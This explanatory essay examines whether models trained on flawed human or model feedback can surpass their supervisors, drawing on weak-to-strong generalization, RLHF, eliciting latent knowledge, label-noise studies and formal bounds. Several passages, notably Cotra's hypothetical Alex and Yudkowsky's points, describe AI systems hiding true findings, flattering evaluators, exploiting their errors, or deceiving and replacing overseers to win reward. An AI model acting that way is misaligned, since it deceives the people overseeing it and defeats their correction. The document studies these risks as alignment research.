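# Whether a Model Trained on a Supervisor's Judgements Can Become Better Than the Supervisor

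## What it means for a model to exceed its supervisor

AI developers shape much of a model's behaviour using the judgements of a supervisor, which may be a person, a team of paid raters or another model. Those judgements contain mistakes, because raters get tired, overlook bugs, misread the question or prefer an answer for the wrong reason. A familiar argument in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want) is that these mistakes also limit the trained model. If training rewards agreement with the supervisor, the best possible result is a model that always agrees, including when the supervisor is wrong. This claimed limit is called the supervisor's ceiling.

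Whether a model can exceed its supervisor matters more as models take on work that people cannot easily check. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human rater could reliably tell whether the code does what the user intended or is safe to run. The same OpenAI researchers also trained models that became more accurate than the weaker models that supervised them, so a supervisor's accuracy does not always limit the model's.

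### How training works

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* (Cotra, 2021) starts with a very simple example, the straight line y = ax + b, which predicts ice cream sales from the temperature and has the parameters a and b. A language model is a far larger function, with billions of parameters, that takes in text and produces text.

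Training uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong the model currently is. If b is 0 and a is 2, the line predicts 20 sales on a day of 10 degrees. If the shop's records show 30 and the loss is the squared difference, the loss is 100. Raising a to 2.1 changes the prediction to 21 and lowers the loss to 81, so a should go up. Gradient descent makes this kind of adjustment to every parameter at once. It calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly while the others stayed fixed, moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. The procedure uses only the recorded sales, so if the shop really sold 25 and a clerk wrote down 30, it still moves the prediction towards 30.

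Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, without a supervisor judging anything. The resulting model has wide knowledge but is awkward to use. Burns and colleagues remark that GPT-4 in this raw state wrote plausible text but did not readily follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune the model through more gradient descent, using material from a supervisor as the training signal.

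A supervisor can provide demonstrations for the model to copy, such as an engineer's chip design or a contractor's good reply to a customer. The loss measures how far the model's attempt is from the human's. Cotra points out that copying alone yields something close to a human. It might run faster than a brain or in thousands of parallel copies, which would let it do more work of the same quality.

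Labelling requires less of the supervisor, who only has to answer a question about an existing case, such as whether the dog in a photograph is a corgi or a beagle, or whether a solution is right. The model learns to predict the supervisor's answer.

With ratings, the model produces the work, the supervisor scores it or says which of two attempts is better, and training pushes the model towards work that scores higher. No one can rate every attempt in a long training run, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the supervisor's ratings, and use it for most of the scoring. A rating scheme therefore includes a labelling scheme, in which the reward model minimises a loss against the supervisor's ratings. The main model then maximises the reward model's output, which adds its own risks because work can score highly without being good.

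### Doing the task and judging it

A model trained on a supervisor's ratings commonly learns to perform a task better than the supervisor could. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips. They had no demonstration for it to copy, because a person cannot easily control a body so unlike a human one, and no formula that would reward a backflip. Instead, a person watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip.

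A reward model turned these choices into scores. It assigned a predicted reward to each moment of a clip and added them up, giving totals R₁ and R₂ for the two clips, and it put the probability that the person would prefer the first clip at

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If two clips have equal total predicted reward, the model gives each a 50% chance of being the one the person prefers, and a lead of one point raises that chance to about 73%. Gradient descent adjusted the reward model until these probabilities fitted the person's choices. Meanwhile, the robot's controller was trained to increase the predicted reward, and the person compared clips of its new attempts. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, Hopper flipped, landed upright and flipped again.

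The researchers who gave that feedback could not have performed the flip through Hopper's body, but they could recognise one, and recognising is often easier than doing. Cotra's examples are athletes, writers and chefs. Plenty of people can tell a world-class one from a talented amateur while being worse than the amateur themselves. In a footnote to *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike, who worked on both the backflip and the 2023 OpenAI paper, roughly estimates the gap between how well OpenAI's contractors could write answers and how well they could evaluate them, on the tasks used for an early instruction-following model, InstructGPT. He puts it at two to three orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, or the difference between one model and another pretrained with 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. The estimate covers one pool of generalist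 workers and one set of tasks, so it would be rash to apply it to others.

Even so, the person's judgement set the standard. A flip that looked right in the clips but was wrong in a way they didn't show would have been judged as good as a correct one. Human judgement failed in one of the 2017 experiments, on the Atari game Qbert. An agent trained on comparisons computed from the game's true score eventually came close to the performance of an agent trained directly on that score. When the same method used comparisons from human contractors, the agent never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch.

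A model can exceed what its supervisor can do while staying within what its supervisor can judge. The dispute over the ceiling is about whether it can also exceed the supervisor's judgement, which is harder. A model does this if it answers the same questions better than its supervisor, even though it learned only from the supervisor's answers after pretraining. Ansh Radhakrishnan, in *Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization*, sorts tasks into those people can do, those they can only evaluate, and those they can neither do nor evaluate accurately. The backflip is in the second group. On tasks in the third group, a model may satisfy its judges and still do the task badly.

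Another approach is to improve the supervisor's judgement, as in the "amplified oversight" of Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), where an AI system might point a person to the lines of a contract that could hide a flaw. This help raises the level a model can reach by matching the supervisor's judgements, but a model that matches them has still not exceeded them.

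Capability, or what a model can do, is also distinct from alignment, or whether it does what people want. Burns and colleagues describe the aim of alignment as steering models that are already capable. They are hopeful because a model that can write complicated code has probably also learned to tell whether code follows the instructions, so the supervisor only has to draw out that knowledge. But a model may know far more medicine than its raters and still give patients the sort of answer that raters like to read. Models more capable than their supervisors are now common, and that alone is little evidence of whether a flawed signal can produce good behaviour.

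### Mathematics, where a program can check the answer

AI has surpassed the best people in mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration in which 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject, objected to how AI companies were approaching mathematics. They still granted that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". Two months later, on 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). It is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for mathematics in which a program can check every step.

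A day later the people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists their reasons. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

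None of this required anyone to follow the argument, and the verdict on the proof came before people understood it. On 22 November, Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had a 265-page draft guide for human readers, but its central inequality still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

If a model surpasses every mathematician with the help of a proof checker, that does not show that a model can surpass a flawed human supervisor, because the checker is hardly flawed. Its verdicts do not depend on taste or attention, and when it accepts a proof of the intended statement, the proof is for practical purposes correct. In 2021, Cotra listed automatically checked proofs among signals of what actually works, as distinct from signals of what a human would do or approve of. She argued that training on what works could find strategies that people would neither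 think of nor recognise as good when they saw them.

Formal proof checking still requires some human judgement. A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who work with Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem written as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ". Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A competent reader can spot the error because the statement is only two lines long. The statement of the recent machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups is harder to check because it depends on some 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had yet to meet anyone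 who claimed to have checked the key definitions carefully.

This human part was small for the Riemann hypothesis, and experts did it well, but it is nearly the whole job for career advice, a summary of a long report or an analysis of a tax proposal. No program can certify that such work is good, so the training signal is somebody's opinion.

### Errors, and a measure of improvement

Judging whether a model has exceeded its supervisor requires a ground truth to compare both with. The ground truth is the correct answer where there is one, and otherwise the judgement the supervisor would give with full information and time to reflect. Nobody can look up that hypothetical judgement, so experimenters mostly use tasks with known answers. They train the model on a flawed supervisor's labels, then score both the model and the supervisor against the known answers.

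Whether a model can exceed its supervisor depends largely on the kind of errors the supervisor makes. A rater whose finger slips on one comparison in twenty makes random errors, which nothing about the case predicts and which cancel out over many cases. A rater who always prefers the longer answer makes systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a model can learn. In the backflip experiments, Christiano and colleagues allowed only for random errors. They assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, so the reward model never put the probability of the expected choice above 95%, however far one clip outscored the other. The label errors in OpenAI's 2023 experiments were largely systematic, because they came from the limits of the weaker model's abilities. Burns and colleagues say errors that depend on the case in this way are much harder to deal with than errors spread evenly.

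The same paper supplied the measure that most later experiments with weak teachers use, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (student trained on ground truth − teacher).

The teacher is the supervising model, and the student is the stronger model that learns from its labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 75%, and an identical student trained on the true answers 90%. The student has gained 15 points out of a possible 30, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than the teacher, any value above 0 means it is better, and 1 means it does as well as the student trained on the true answers.

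The ratio does not measure the size of the gain. It is also 0.5 when the teacher scores 88%, the student scores 89% and the top score is 90%. The top score is not an absolute limit, although Burns and colleagues call it the "strong ceiling". In the 2017 experiments, a model trained on human comparisons played the driving game Enduro better than a model trained on the game's own score with one standard method, apparently because the raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car.

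If the 60% teacher and the 75% student from earlier both answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, the student can get 15 more right only by disagreeing with the teacher, mostly on questions the teacher gets wrong. It might correct 22 of the teacher's 40 mistakes and miss 7 of the 60 questions the teacher got right. If those questions had been in the training data, with the teacher's answers as labels, the loss would have counted all 29 disagreements as errors, including the 22 corrections.

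## The argument that the training signal is a ceiling

In the last example, a student corrected 22 of its teacher's mistakes, and the loss would have counted every correction as an error. The argument for a ceiling extends that observation to all of training in three steps.

1. Training lowers the loss, and the loss is lowest for the model that best predicts the signal.
2. Wherever the signal departs from the truth in a predictable way, a truthful model has a higher loss than a model that repeats the supervisor's mistake.
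3. More data, longer training and a larger model all help training find whatever lowers the loss. They remove the truthful model's penalty by making the model match the signal, errors included.

If this argument is right, a more capable student becomes a more exact copy of its supervisor's judgement rather than a better judge. When the supervisor gives ratings instead of labels, that copy is the reward model. The argument depends heavily on the word "predictable" in step 2, as a small calculation shows.

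### A supervisor who is wrong one time in five

Suppose a supervisor answers a long list of yes/no questions. One question in five contains a double negative, which the supervisor always misreads, so those answers are wrong. The other answers are right, which makes the supervisor 80% accurate.

For yes/no labels, a standard loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the supervisor's answer. Because the logarithm is natural, the loss is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A model that was certain of the supervisor's answer has a loss of 0, and one that gave it a 50% chance has a loss of about 0.69.

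One model has learned to predict this supervisor. It gives the right answer to ordinary questions and the wrong answer to double negatives, always with full confidence, and its loss is zero. A second model gives the true answer every time and states 80% confidence in it. On four questions out of five the supervisor agrees, and the model pays −ln 0.8, or 0.22. On the fifth the supervisor disagrees, and it pays −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The average is

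0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 ≈ 0.50 nats per question.

Changing the stated confidence does not help. The average loss rises to about 0.93 nats at 99% confidence and is 0.59 at 60%. The truthful model could reduce its average loss to about 0.14 nats, but no lower, by being nearly certain on ordinary questions and barely more than 50% confident on double negatives. To get from 0.14 to zero, a model has to favour the wrong answer on double negatives.

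Now suppose that the supervisor reads perfectly but presses the wrong button on a random fifth of the questions. Nothing about a question shows whether the supervisor will slip on it. If a model gives probability q to the true answer, its expected loss on any new question is

−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = 0.8, where it equals 0.50. No model of any size can beat that. A large one could memorise the slips in its training questions, but this would not help it predict new ones. The best predictor of the supervisor is therefore the same model as the truthful one, and if it simply gives the answer it considers more likely, it is right every time. Here the supervisor's 80% is no ceiling at all, because random errors average out.

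So the ceiling holds only if the supervisor's errors can be predicted from the case itself and are frequent enough in such cases to make the wrong answer the more likely label. If the supervisor misread only 40% of double negatives, the best predictor of the supervisor's labels would still give the true answer a 60% chance.

### Human raters and what they reward

Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the argument to human raters in point 20 of *AGI Ruin*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of reasons for expecting very powerful AI to kill everyone. He writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a model that learns their feedback accurately learns a wrong description of what people want. The best explanation of the raters' scores includes their psychology, and it correctly predicts that work that triggers their mistakes will score higher. Yudkowsky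 argues that this pattern really exists in the raters' behaviour, so a more intelligent learner finds it sooner.

The same paragraph contains a much stronger claim, that perfectly maximising the rewards human operators assign would kill them. This does not follow from the point about prediction. The stronger claim requires a system that pursues reward and is powerful enough to find actions like those in his point 18, where an AI secures a high reward by deceiving or replacing the people who give it. The claim about prediction requires only that the errors have a pattern and that the learner can detect it.

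In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra considers a model that knows better than its evaluators. A hypothetical company, Magma, trains a model called Alex on many kinds of difficult task, using human feedback and other measures of performance. By the end, Alex understands science, its own training and its evaluators' psychology. When the evaluators are wrong about something and Alex is right, an honest answer predictably earns less reward than the answer they believe. Cotra gives the example of the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward by hiding or softening the discovery than by reporting it plainly.

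Most of Cotra's cases are less dramatic. People tend to like quick fixes, and they underrate rare disasters and harms spread thinly over many victims. Alex could therefore get more reward by making a supply chain more efficient from day to day but fragile in a crisis, because managers would notice the efficiency but not the fragility until a crisis came. She expects that hiring more thoughtful evaluators and giving them more time would help with everyday problems but would not remove the incentive to exploit their errors, since some errors would remain and Alex would be good at spotting them.

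Her larger conclusion, that such a model would probably take over from humans, rests on three simplifying assumptions: that AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training is enough to produce a model that can transform science, and that the companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She says she adopts the first and third as a starting point for discussion, not because she believes them. Her point about honest answers doesn't depend on any of the three. She also grants that a model that only flattered its evaluators in the laboratory would do limited harm, of the kind students, consultants and advertisers already do.

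In Cotra's story, the model, Alex, performs only at its supervisor's level because training rewards it for giving a worse answer than the one it knows. A developer who looked only at Alex's answers might never learn that it knew more.

### The human simulator and the direct translator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe two models that the same training could produce, one that reproduces human judgement and one that goes beyond it. In their example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system contains a predictor, which works out what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and a few would make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there.

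If the predictor can forecast what a doctored camera will show, its internal calculations must somehow reflect the doctoring. To extract that information, the developers train another component, the reporter, to use the predictor's calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. The training labels come from people who see the video and the list of actions and say what they think happened.

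The resulting reporter might be a direct translator, which converts the predictor's picture of the vault into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The reporter might instead be a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and actions and gives that as its answer. When a theft is clever enough to fool people, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

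The labels come from people, so simulating people is in one sense the correct way to produce them. If the labellers make any mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss than the direct translator because it reproduces those mistakes. If they make none, both reporters have exactly the same loss, so even perfect labels do not guarantee that training will produce a truthful model.

Something other than the loss has to break the tie, and it could favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. They imagine people in that world who see only the total number of live cells in each large block and explain what they see as moving "objects". A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each object, so the storage it needs grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. A human simulator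 needs only the people's rules of thumb about how objects behave, which grow more slowly. Once the patterns are large enough, the simulator is the simpler program, and a training method that tends to find simple programs would find it first. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

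The 2021 report also considers how clean the labels would have to be. If training needs only 10,000 labels to arrive at the direct translator, it can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Collecting a billion labels without a single error would take a rate of about one in a billion, which its writers think people might reach with enough care. They propose several ways to make the task easier:

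- The loss could be more forgiving. It would compare each answer with an alternative and penalise it only when a person judges it unambiguously worse, so that a truthful answer costs nothing where the person is merely unsure.
- An AI critic could point out how the person might be wrong. People would then withhold judgement on doubtful cases, which does no harm as long as enough confident judgements remain.
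- Developers could search for the few labels with the most influence on which reporter emerges, then check those again or discard them.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" disagrees with Yudkowsky about which problem to attack first. In an earlier essay, he concentrates on errors in the labels. The paper argues that developers have many promising ways to reduce or tolerate such errors, and that the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator is more likely to be a fundamental obstacle. Its reason is that a training method with a built-in tendency towards the direct translator would also tolerate a small number of bad labels, though nobody could say how small until someone had found such a method.

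### What the formal results prove

Three recent papers prove versions of the ceiling argument. Each shows that a learner's error cannot fall below a certain level, however many labels it receives. How much these limits matter in practice depends on each theorem's assumptions about the labels.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats feedback as a message that passes through a narrow channel. What a person really wants first becomes a judgement in the person's head, and the judgement then becomes a label or rating. Both stages lose information. The capacity C limits how much one piece of feedback can reveal, on average, about what the person wants. Suppose that the person might want any of M different things, all equally likely, and that choosing an action suited to the wrong one costs at least L. Cao uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that connects missing information with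 unavoidable error, to show that the average loss is at least

L × (1 − (C + log 2) / log M)

whenever that number is positive. Take 1,024 possibilities, a cost of 1 for every wrong choice, and feedback that carries 3 bits. Telling 1,024 possibilities apart takes 10 bits, and log 2 is 1 bit, so the floor is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The learner chooses wrongly at least 60% of the time.

The number of labels does not appear in this formula because, in Cao's set-up, each target comes with its own single piece of feedback. Extra labels help the learner interpret feedback in general, but they carry no further information about the current target. This assumption limits the formula's scope. If one stable set of preferences lay behind many judgements, the information could accumulate, and four independent 3-bit messages could in principle pick out one possibility in 1,024. The proof also selects the target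 independently of the context, so the context contains no hints about what the person wants, whereas a model with wide knowledge of people often has such hints.

*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) proves a more general lower bound on error from three main assumptions. The first is that all the information about the truth that reaches the learner comes through human supervision. The second is that training succeeds in the limit, so the model's loss against the human signal approaches the lowest possible value. The third is that every model with that lowest loss has an error on the truth at least some amount γ higher than the best available model's. Under these assumptions, the trained model's error on the truth stays at least γ above the best available model's.

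The proof is correct, but the third assumption nearly states the conclusion. If every model that best fits the signal falls short by γ, a model that converges on the best fit will fall short by γ. The hard part is showing that a real signal meets the assumption. The labels from the supervisor who pressed the wrong button at random did not meet it, because the model that best fitted them was right about every question. Rodriguez Dominguez lists annotation noise as one of three sources of the floor, along with distorted preferences and the meaning lost when people put judgements into words. But with unlimited data, noise that averages to zero need not produce a floor.

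His experiments are most informative about what removes a floor. One measured how often a scoring rule preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A score representing human supervision alone did so 69.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 86.8% when correctness made up a quarter of the score and human supervision the rest, to 98.3% when correctness made up half, and to 100% when it made up three quarters. The extra signal was the right answer itself, so the final 100% was guaranteed. The results on real human preferences are weak evidence for a floor, because even the best model trained on human labels alone agreed with held-out human comparisons only 45.7% of the time, which is worse than chance.

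*NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) assumes less and reaches a sharper conclusion. It deals with instructions that have more than one reasonable meaning. Suppose someone tells a language model to label comments "toxic" or "safe" and doesn't mention sarcasm. The comment "That was a brilliant move, genius" is toxic if sarcastic personal attacks count, but safe if only literal insults do. The model adopts one reading, and its labels don't show whether the person intended that reading.

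Suppose the two readings disagree on 10% of comments. The proof that no learner can be safe from error goes as follows.

1. The labels have the same distribution whichever reading the person intended, because the labelling model doesn't know the intention. Whatever a learner does with them, it ends up with the same classifier, or the same random mixture of classifiers, in both situations.
2. On each comment where the readings disagree, the classifier gives one answer. That answer can be right under at most one of the readings, so it is wrong under the other.
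3. The classifier's error rate under the first reading and its error rate under the second must therefore add up to at least 10%.
4. If two numbers add up to at least 10%, the larger is at least 5%.

In general, if two targets disagree on a fraction D of cases but produce identical labels, every learner has an expected error of at least D/2 on at least one of them, however many labels it sees. For the two readings, which disagree on 10% of the comments, a learner can reach this bound by ignoring the labels and tossing a coin to choose between them. It picks the wrong reading half the time, so its expected error is 5% whichever reading is right.

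This is a worst case over two possible targets, and Anahtarci notes that it does not put a floor under the error on one particular target. A learner that copies the labels has an error rate of zero if the labelling model happened to choose the intended reading, and 10% if it did not. The proof also needs the labels to be exactly as likely under one target as under the other. If the intended reading influenced them even slightly, enough labels would reveal it and the floor would disappear. Clearer instructions can also remove the floor. In a test on a small language model, Qwen 2.5-3B, one wording of a prompt gave a floor above zero and a paraphrase gave a floor of zero, although a result of zero does not prove that an instruction is unambiguous.

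The same proof applies to the supervisor who misreads double negatives. In one possible world, double negatives mean what the supervisor thinks they mean and all the supervisor's answers are correct, while in another they mean the opposite and the supervisor gets every one of them wrong. The labels are identical in both worlds, but the true answers differ on 20% of questions, so a learner that has only the labels must have an expected error of at least 10% in at least one of them. To tell which world it is in, the learner needs information about English that it can't get from the supervisor's answers.

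### What the argument assumes

The theorems are about what a learner can find out from its labels, while Cotra's argument and the human simulator are about what training rewards once the model has found it out. Both forms of the ceiling depend on idealised conditions, and real training departs from all of them.

The three steps assume a learner with unlimited data. With limited data, a model may never learn the pattern in its supervisor's errors. An ideal learner might begin by expecting true answers and adopt an extra rule only when the evidence for it outweighs the rule's complexity. If "reverse the double negatives" takes 1,000 bits (693 nats) to specify and saves 0.50 nats per question, the learner adopts it after about 1,400 questions. If the supervisor's errors affected only 1% of questions, the saving would fall to 0.056 nats and the learner would need more than 12,000. Before reaching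 those numbers of questions, it stays more accurate than its supervisor. Actual networks do not follow this rule exactly, but they do need more data to learn rare and complicated errors than common and simple ones. A preference for longer answers is simple, so a model can learn it even from scarce data.

A network trained to convergence, the point where the loss stops falling, may learn the supervisor's mistakes as well as the true pattern. If it learns the true pattern first, developers can stop training before it learns the mistakes and keep a model that is more accurate than its labels. This is called early stopping, and it backfires when the mistakes are easier to learn than the true pattern.

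The argument's most clearly false assumption is that the labels are the only source of information. A pretrained language model has been trained on a vast amount of English and can interpret a double negative, which is enough to escape the floor in Anahtarci's theorem. Step 2 still holds, though, because the loss is still zero for the model that copies the supervisor and at least 0.14 for the one that favours the truth. Pretraining may even make copying easier, since a model that has learned a lot about people is better at predicting their mistakes. Information has a more dependable effect when developers put it into the training signal. If they include a program's test results in its score, the model with the lowest loss is then one closer to the truth. The correctness signal worked this way in Rodriguez Dominguez's experiments.

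Yudkowsky doubts that outside information will help equally with everything. In point 21 of MIRI's list, he observes that a false belief about the world leads to failed predictions, which training then corrects. Training does not similarly correct a goal that produces low loss on the training cases but is wrong elsewhere. Written text contains abundant evidence about what people value, so a model can learn that as a matter of fact, but he worries that no similar correction makes the model act on it.

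The ceiling argument also depends on a model in use meeting the same sort of cases as in training. The loss measures behaviour only on the training cases, so it does not limit how much better or worse than the supervisor the model can be on different ones. A developer could remove every double negative from the training questions. The supervisor would then be right about all the remaining questions, a truthful model would not be penalised, and a model that understood English might later answer double negatives correctly. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar strategy for the vault, training the reporter only on situations simple enough for people to judge with confidence. This works if training produces the direct translator, but the human simulator would also perform perfectly in every simple situation and then fail on the first theft that people cannot detect. Training on reliable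 labels therefore allows a model to exceed the supervisor but does not guarantee that it will.

Finally, the argument depends on the loss fully determining the model, which it does not do even in principle. Developers often add a penalty for complexity, so a model may not learn a complicated pattern of the supervisor's errors if learning it would reduce the loss only slightly. Models with the same loss can also work quite differently inside. Yudkowsky himself argues in point 16 that training hard on an exact loss does not create a model that keeps pursuing that loss in new situations. His evidence is human evolution, which selected strictly for passing on genes and produced people who use contraception. He sees this as another reason for pessimism, because a model's goals might be wrong even if its supervisor were always right. But if a model's motivations can differ from what its training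 rewarded, it is at least possible for a flawed signal to produce a model with good motivations.

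## How a model can beat its teacher by averaging out random errors

Decades before language models existed, psychologists asked experts to judge some cases, fitted a simple formula to each expert's judgements and then used the formula in the expert's place. They call this method judgemental bootstrapping. Although the formula was never fitted to the correct answers, it often came closer to them than the expert did. It could do this because people apply their own policies inconsistently. A tired or distracted clinician may rate the same patient differently on two occasions, while a formula gives the same rating both times.

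### Clinicians and the formulas fitted to them

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested the method on 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using the patient's 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced the psychologist's ratings. He then compared both the ratings and the weighted sums with the patients' actual diagnoses.

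Goldberg measured accuracy as a correlation with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The typical clinician scored 0.28 and the typical formula 0.31. The gain was small, but 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the clinician whose judgements they were fitted to. When he fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the clinicians in 72% of the comparisons.

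An equation that psychologists had worked out a few years earlier explains where the gain comes from:

clinician's accuracy = G × E × S + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − S²)

formula's accuracy = G × E

- E is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum of the 11 scores.
- S is how closely the clinician's ratings follow the clinician's own formula.
- G is how well that formula agrees with the best possible one.
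- C reflects any valid insight of the clinician's that a weighted sum leaves out, such as noticing that two scores matter only in combination.

For the typical clinician, E was 0.46, S was 0.77, G was 0.68 and C was 0.08. Replacing the clinician with the formula raises S to 1, which adds about 0.07 to the accuracy, but loses the clinician's extra insight, which lowers it by about 0.05. The formula is therefore more accurate by 0.02 or 0.03. But among 181 patients from one of the seven hospitals and clinics in the data, the clinicians' extra insight was worth more (C was 0.19), and they were more accurate than their formulas (0.20 against 0.13).

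Colin Camerer concluded in 1981 that bootstrapping should improve judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth's 2008 meta-analysis of five decades of studies also found that the formulas usually did better than the judges. Robyn Dawes complicated the explanation by finding that random weights predicted about as well as weights fitted to an expert, provided that each had the right sign. Much of the benefit therefore comes from adding up the evidence consistently. The expert mainly contributes knowledge of which evidence matters and whether it should raise or lower the prediction.

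Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians. This average scored 0.35, better than the typical formula, and a formula fitted to it did no better. A formula fitted to one clinician removes that person's inconsistency but keeps their quirks, such as giving too much weight to a favourite scale. Averaging many clinicians' ratings also cancels the quirks that differ from person to person.

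The composite still did much worse than a simple sum of five scores, chosen with knowledge of real diagnoses, which reached 0.44. Little random error remained in the composite, so most of that gap probably reflects mistakes the clinicians shared. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning that if judges share a misconception about the evidence, a formula that imitates them will reproduce it.

### Networks trained on mostly random labels

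A neural network has far more parameters than Goldberg's formulas, so it could memorise its supervisor's mistakes instead of averaging them out. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, measured how much random error networks can tolerate. For each correctly labelled image, they added a number of examples with random labels.

A network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, still identified more than 90% of new digits with up to 100 random labels for every clean one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy stayed above 85% with ten random labels for every clean one. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, the right answer was among the network's five best guesses more than 70% of the time with five random labels for every clean one.

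Even if a handwritten digit has 100 random labels for every correct one, the correct label is the most common by a narrow margin. A random label is correct one time in ten, so among 101 labels for a handwritten 3, "3" appears about 11 times and each other digit about 10 times.

A network can learn from that margin because each training update averages over a batch of examples. The random labels pull the parameters in different directions and roughly cancel out, while the small surplus of correct labels always pulls the same way. When Rolnick and colleagues simulated an infinitely large batch, extra noise did not reduce accuracy. With finite batches, increasing the batch size and taking smaller steps helped.

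Noise also increases the amount of data a network needs. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

When the errors were random, a more capable student was less affected by them. With 100 random labels for every clean one, the simplest network tested got about 40% of the digits right, while a more powerful one got 91%. Under the ceiling argument, the more powerful network should have done worse, because a more capable student would copy its supervisor's errors more exactly.

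The researchers also tried errors that favoured particular wrong answers. They used 20 noisy labels for every clean one and gradually made one wrong digit more common. Accuracy held up until that digit was almost as common as the correct one. When the two were equally common, accuracy fell to around 50%, about what choosing between them at random would give.

In all these tests, the errors depended at most on which digit the image showed. The experiments did not cover systematic errors that depended on how a digit was written, such as an annotator reading every seven with a crossbar as a four.

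Even random errors can do damage when data is limited. Jiang and Yang (2020), in *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels*, report that deep networks tend to memorise wrong labels and perform worse as a result. This is compatible with the MNIST result, because Rolnick and colleagues added noisy examples to a fixed number of clean ones, whereas in an ordinary dataset every wrong label replaces a right one. They found that losing correct examples does more harm than gaining noisy ones.

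### Chess models that outplay their teachers

A language model trained on human decisions learns a probability for each possible choice, so its performance also depends on how it chooses among them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained separate models on human games from the website Lichess, using players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in a written record of a game, without seeing the board or being told the rules or how good the players were.

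The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, which made them better than every player they had learned from. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

The two successes depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model chooses its most likely option. Suppose a model gives a good move a 40% chance and two different blunders 30% each. At temperature 1, it plays the good move 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the good move's chance rises to 90%. At 0.001, the setting that produced the ratings of about 1500, the model plays it almost every time.

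Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature is necessary in an idealised version of this set-up, where the model has unlimited data and every expert is equally likely to have made any given decision.

1. The model with the lowest loss gives each move the average of the probabilities that the experts give it.
2. If the model follows those odds, its expected score is the average of the experts' expected scores.
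3. An average cannot be higher than the best expert's score, so the model cannot beat the best expert.

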